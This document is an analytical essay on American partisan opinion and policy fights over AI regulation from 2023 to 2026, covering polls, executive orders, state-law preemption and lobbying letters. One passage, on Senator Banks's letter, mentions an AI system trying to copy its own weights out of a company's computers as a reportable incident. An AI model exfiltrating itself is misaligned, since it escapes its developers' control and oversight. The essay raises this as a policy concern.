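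The figures on companies are more surprising, because the companies did not change hands in January 2025. Republicans and Democrats had almost the same level of confidence in them in 2024, but by 2026 the gap was 12 points. Republicans may have warmed to the companies, and Democrats may have cooled towards them, because company leaders were praising Trump at dinner.

Fox News (2026) found in a January poll of 1,005 voters that 63% had little faith in the federal government's ability to regulate AI, about the same as in 2023. But 57% of those who called themselves supporters of MAGA, Trump's political movement, were confident in the government's ability to do so.

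By the autumn of 2026, Democrats were more worried about AI than Republicans. AP-NORC, a research centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago, surveyed 2,140 adults that September and found that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too quickly (Labow 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*).

The gap between the parties reversed around the time the presidency changed hands. The exact timing is unclear because Pew's 2023 and 2025 surveys are nearly two years apart, and some Republicans may have become less worried before Trump returned. The AP-NORC question also differs from Pew's.

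Neither question measures fear of catastrophe very well, since "daily life" could mean homework and fake videos as easily as biological weapons. In a more direct Politico poll in September 2026, 63% of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, according to *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026). They were split on whether the country should slow down to reduce that risk even if it might fall behind, and Trump's voters were particularly keen to keep the lead.

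### What both parties want

Most people in both parties would accept slower AI progress in return for rules. Vigers and Lall, in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, describe a Gallup survey in which 80% of adults would keep rules on safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. Only 9% preferred to develop it as fast as possible with fewer rules. In the same survey, 79% thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. Many Americans therefore want the rules and also the lead that Trump says those rules would lose. They may think the country can have both, or may not have thought much about the conflict.

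How much the parties differ depends heavily on the question. Axios' *Vanderbilt poll finds bipartisan support for AI regulations* (2026) reports that slightly more Republicans than Democrats favoured regulating AI. At about the same time, Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) found Democrats 24 points more likely than Republicans to say the government had done too little. In May, Fox News (2026) asked whether protecting the public interest or encouraging innovation should come first, and found only a small difference between the parties.

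| Position | Republicans | Democrats | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favour regulating AI | 61% | 56% | Axios |
| Put the public interest before innovation | 77% | 83% | Fox News |
| Keep safety rules even if AI develops more slowly | 79% | 88% | Vigers and Lall |
| Want more regulation | 61% | 74% | Navigator Research |
| AI is developing too quickly | 54% | 76% | Labow |
| The government has done too little to regulate AI | 53% | 77% | Annenberg Public Policy Center |

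The gap between the parties is widest when pollsters ask people to judge current policy. A Republican who wants strict rules may not want to tell a pollster that Trump's government has failed to provide them. The surveys also differ in date and sample, so small differences between rows mean little. AP-NORC also asked what the government's priorities should be, and about eight in ten adults said it was very or extremely important to keep AI under human control. The figures were similar in both parties.

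The AP-NORC survey did find party differences that match what Trump says. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that Republicans cared more than Democrats about economic growth and competition with countries such as China. In the May Fox News poll, about six in ten Republicans wanted the United States to act independently on AI regulation, while about six in ten Democrats wanted it to coordinate with other countries. When Trump told the United Nations that he rejected global control of AI, most of his voters probably agreed.

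The public does not firmly associate AI with either party. Annenberg asked 1,330 adults whether Harris would have handled eight issues better than Trump. On AI regulation, 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans said she would have. That 65-point gap is very large, but it was the smallest of the eight. The gaps on immigration, inflation and the economy were 75 or 76 points.

Three polls in September 2026 differed on which party voters trusted more on AI. Rothschild's *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (2026) reports a small Republican lead in a New York Times/Siena poll. Two weeks later, Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026) put the Democrats ahead, 42% to 29%. AP-NORC found the parties almost level, with 39% of adults trusting neither. The answer options probably explain part of the difference, since Quinnipiac recorded "no difference" only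 when respondents volunteered it.

### Polls with a sponsor

Groups that campaign for AI regulation also commission polls, which tend to show higher support for it. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause, published a poll of Republican voters on 22 May 2026, the day after Trump postponed his testing order. Kahn reports that 79% wanted the government to test AI models for safety before release, and 87% wanted it to have the power to block models that posed a national security threat.

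Few people would oppose blocking something already described in the question as a threat. The harder issues are who decides what counts as a threat, how long the decision takes, and whether a Democratic president should have the same power.

The AI Policy Institute, which also favours regulation, tried to address part of this problem in *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) by attaching a counterargument to each choice. The 1,007 likely voters polled preferred mandatory safety standards to no regulation by 78% to 8%, and to a ban on more powerful systems by 66% to 21%. But having no regulation at all is a weak alternative, and few politicians openly defend it. The poll's question about a formal review before release is closer to the real dispute in Washington, and the Star-Telegram reports that 64% of Republicans and 76% of Democrats supported such a review.

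Most Republicans probably do want some oversight of AI, as sponsored polls suggest, since Gallup and Fox News found much the same. The sponsored polls are a less reliable guide to how many Republicans want it, and they rarely show what voters would give up for it.

The Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group worried about technology's effects on children, commissioned its own survey. Its *Trump voters in red states oppose AI accelerationism* reports that Trump voters in Republican states were more supportive of candidates who would regulate AI companies and make them liable for harm. The institute also showed people statements about AI, and they agreed more strongly with those from Pope Leo XIV and the Republican senator Josh Hawley than with those from Andreessen, a venture capitalist.

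### Whether voters follow their leaders

If Republicans take their views on AI from Trump, their opinions can't explain his. The change in party positions after 2024 somewhat fits this pattern, and voters certainly follow leaders on other subjects. In *Does Party Trump Ideology?* (2019), which didn't cover AI policies, the political scientists Michael Barber and Jeremy Pope told some people that Trump supported a liberal policy and others that he supported the conservative alternative. Many Republicans moved towards whichever position they heard was his.

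Research on AI itself has mostly measured how people's views vary with party, without testing why. Dolan (2026) reports in *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* that Sophie Borwein and her colleagues surveyed about 6,000 adults in the United States and Canada on what AI would do to prices, products and jobs. The researchers grouped people statistically by their pattern of answers and found four sets of beliefs. People who saw AI as a threat favoured policies to delay or stop job losses, whereas optimists favoured retraining and other help with adapting. These beliefs lined up with party preferences. But the researchers did not tell anyone what a party leader thought, so the study can't separate people who follow a leader from people who chose a leader they already agreed with.

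Republicans remained concerned about AI safety immediately after Trump's posts of September 2026, in which he called fears about AI's threat to humanity a hoax. The online poll *Trump and AI* (2026) surveyed 1,007 likely voters, beginning the day after his main post. Among Republicans, 73% said safety was their own priority in AI and 18% chose innovation, but only 28% thought Trump put safety first. While 77% approved of his work as president, only 40% approved of his AI policy, and 42% were not sure about it. The poll was small, its sponsorship is uncertain, and opinion might have moved later.

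Anthropic's reputation is further evidence that Republican voters don't simply follow Trump. In February 2026 he ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products. If Republicans copied his dislikes, they should have turned against it. But the Washington Times (2026) reports that Republicans' and Democrats' views of Anthropic differed by only one point in a May poll on companies' reputations. The other AI companies in the poll had become relatively more popular with Republicans. Perhaps Anthropic would have too without the dispute, or perhaps most voters had never heard of it.

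Republicans seem to follow Trump on whether the government can be trusted with AI, but much less on whether AI needs rules. This makes sense because the question of trust is largely a judgement about Trump.

### Officials and Biden's order

Politicians in the two parties once agreed on AI more than they do now. In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff combined a survey of state legislators with case studies of AI laws that Idaho, Colorado and Illinois passed between 2019 and 2022. They emailed 7,355 legislators in December 2021 and got answers from 129 offices in 44 states. The response rate of about 2% is very low, although the respondents looked fairly similar to legislators in general. The survey and the case studies both showed broad bipartisan support for regulation.

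Jacobson and colleagues think this agreement depended on AI not yet being associated with either party. Supporters of a bill could present it as a matter of insurance or hiring and avoid subjects on which the parties already had fixed positions. They could also rely on academics, whom both parties would listen to. The agreement weakened as lobbying became more organised and legislators moved from studying AI to restricting it. Civil rights groups and technology executives can each put off one party because they are known allies of the other.

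*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025), which uses surveys from 2022 and 2023, found Republican officials less supportive than Democratic officials of government regulation of AI in general. They were also less supportive of checking hiring software for bias, regulating AI in sentencing and parole, and retraining workers who lose their jobs to AI. Republican voters, however, were more worried about AI than Democratic voters at the time.

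Biden's October 2023 order tied AI closely to Democratic causes. In its statement of principles, Biden said workers needed a "seat at the table, including through collective bargaining", and he told the Labor Department to consult unions about its guidance for employers. The civil rights section covered policing, sentencing, housing and public benefits, on which the parties had disagreed for decades. Unions and civil rights groups had pressed for this attention to present harms. In Paris in 2025, Vance also promised workers a seat at the table but left out collective bargaining.

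Republicans objected to the order for reasons that didn't require believing AI was safe. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, the senior Republican on the Senate commerce committee, complained that it created barriers to innovation. In Iowa that December, Trump complained about censorship. In March 2024, a House subcommittee led by the Republican Nancy Mace held a hearing called "White House Overreach on AI".

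The Republican platform of July 2024 combined the two complaints, promising to repeal a "dangerous Executive Order that hinders AI Innovation, and imposes Radical Leftwing ideas". In its place, the party supported AI development based on free speech and "human flourishing", a phrase that religious conservatives and technology investors could both like. In his order of 23 January 2025, Trump named "human flourishing" as one of the purposes of American dominance in AI.

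The platform is limited evidence of party pressure on Trump, because his campaign controlled the drafting and he had already made the promise in Iowa seven months earlier. But it turned one line in a rally speech into a commitment shared by every Republican running that year, which would have made it awkward to keep the order.

### The fight over state laws

Preemption of state AI laws divided Republicans in Congress more openly than Biden's order had. In May 2025 the House passed Trump's main budget bill by a single vote. The bill included a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws, which Cruz championed in the Senate. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, negotiated a milder version with him and then abandoned it. Her state, Tennessee, had passed a law to protect musicians from AI copies of their voices. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

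*Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*, an article by political scientists in the Cobb County Courier, points out that the vote put senators on the same side as most Americans, who wanted regulation. But the vote exaggerates how much the senators agreed. Cruz voted to remove his own proposal once it was clearly going to fail, and others who had supported it presumably did the same. The vote shows that the ban had too little support to survive and that no senator except Thom Tillis of North Carolina wanted to be on record defending it.

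The argument continued after the defeat. By November, the party's populist wing was increasingly at odds with its Silicon Valley supporters (Tech Brew, 2025), and Senate Republicans had begun investigating large AI companies over child safety. Republican leaders then tried and failed again to attach preemption to a bill that Congress had to pass, according to Toscano and Stone (2026) in *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*.

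Trump took up the cause himself on 8 December, in a post quoted in Raw Story's *'Destroyed in its infancy!' Trump makes major AI policy announcement*. He wrote that there must be "only One Rulebook", and that AI would be destroyed in its infancy if companies needed 50 approvals. In the order he signed three days later, he told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, told the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered onerous, and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states that had them. He also told Sacks and Kratsios to draft a "minimally burdensome" national law for Congress.

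This is the clearest case of Trump siding with the technology right against the rest of his coalition. The Republican-controlled Congress had just refused twice to do what he was trying to do by order. In one concession, the order said that the proposed national law should not override state protections for children, the rules the populist right cared about most.

Some Republican states still tried to regulate AI. According to Politico's *Poll* (2026), Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, opposed preemption and tried but failed to pass an AI "bill of rights". The Trump administration told Republican legislators in Utah that it categorically opposed their AI safety bill. Dean Ball, the lead author of Trump's Action Plan, told Politico that most Republican voters did not accept that the country would be best off with no AI rules at all.

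### Two letters in May 2026

Republicans outside the technology right lobbied the White House while officials were arguing over the testing order. On 13 May Senator Jim Banks of Indiana wrote to five senior officials (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Senator Banks calls for strong AI oversight*, 2026). He praised their handling of Mythos but said the discussion had to go well beyond hacking. He raised "unresolved questions" about whether people could keep powerful AI systems under control, a subject Trump had hardly mentioned.

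Banks asked when companies should have to report security information to the government, and what should happen if a company refused to share a model. His examples of incidents worth reporting included China stealing a model's weights and an AI system trying to copy its own weights out of a company's computers. These questions raise the possibility of returning to the compulsory reports that Biden had ordered and Trump had cancelled, although Banks did not say so.

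Banks wanted America to be first to build AI that does AI research better than people, and he was not asking for a slowdown. He opposed an arms control treaty with China because he expected China to cheat. His test for talks was whether the United States would want a safety policy even if China ignored it. Trump usually treats safeguards as something that would let China win, whereas Banks thought some were worth having whatever China did.

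Hawley had gone further the previous September, when he and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that would make developers submit advanced models to the Department of Energy for testing before release.

The other letter, organised by the conservative group Humans First, came the following week from Bannon and more than 60 other Trump loyalists. According to Kahn, the signatories wanted the government to test and approve powerful models before release. This was much stricter than the voluntary draft Trump was about to turn down, and closer to the drug-style licence Wiles had just disowned. Kahn adds that many religious Christians see AI as a kind of false god, so some of the hostility on the right has little to do with hacking or jobs.

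Some conservatives who distrust AI companies also distrust the government. In June, Blaze Media's *After fierce debate, Trump opts for federal controls in AI development* (2026) accepted that the government should stop AI companies from harming people, but warned that a future left-wing administration could use Trump's order as a precedent for blocking models over "misinformation". Sacks had reportedly used a similar argument with Trump. The argument is effective because it appeals to populists as well as investors.

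### Whose wishes the presidents followed

Biden signed a long executive order on AI in 2023, a year when Republicans were the more worried party by 13 points, so he was not responding to alarm among Democratic voters. Organised groups in his coalition influenced the sections on workers and civil rights, and scientists, officials and company heads influenced most of the rest.

Trump's promise to repeal Biden's order suited more of his coalition. In 2024, with Biden in office, 70% of Republicans lacked confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI. A voter could worry about AI but dislike Biden's way of controlling it, and so welcome the repeal. The complaint about censorship was aimed at these voters, while the complaint about innovation was closer to what investors wanted.

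During 2025 Trump's words and actions moved towards the technology right. He pressed ahead with preemption even though most Republicans wanted AI rules, the Senate had rejected the ban on state laws, and Republican governors were defending their own legislation. The influence of Sacks and other officials who shared the investors' views can explain this, as can Trump's own dislike of having 50 states involved in approving anything, but voters' preferences can't.

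In the spring of 2026, those asking for tests included Bannon's populists, security-minded senators and the treasury secretary. Trump sided with Sacks in May, but in June he signed an order containing most of what the officials wanted. The order did not give the populists an approval system and contained little that only they had sought. Within the coalition, officials worried about the banks seem to have had more influence than activists with more public support.

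Trump could disappoint so many voters on AI partly because few of them cared much about it. In December 2025 only 7% of Americans put AI among the five issues that the president and Congress should focus on, according to Navigator Research. The figure rose to 11% in August 2026, 16% in September and 21% in October, about level with crime and taxes but far below the 61% for the cost of living. An unpopular AI policy therefore carried almost no electoral risk in 2025 and a small one by the time of the September accord. The accord does not seem to have satisfied many people. Eight days after Trump signed it, Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026) reported a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which most voters thought his administration was not taking the risks seriously enough and wanted new regulations.
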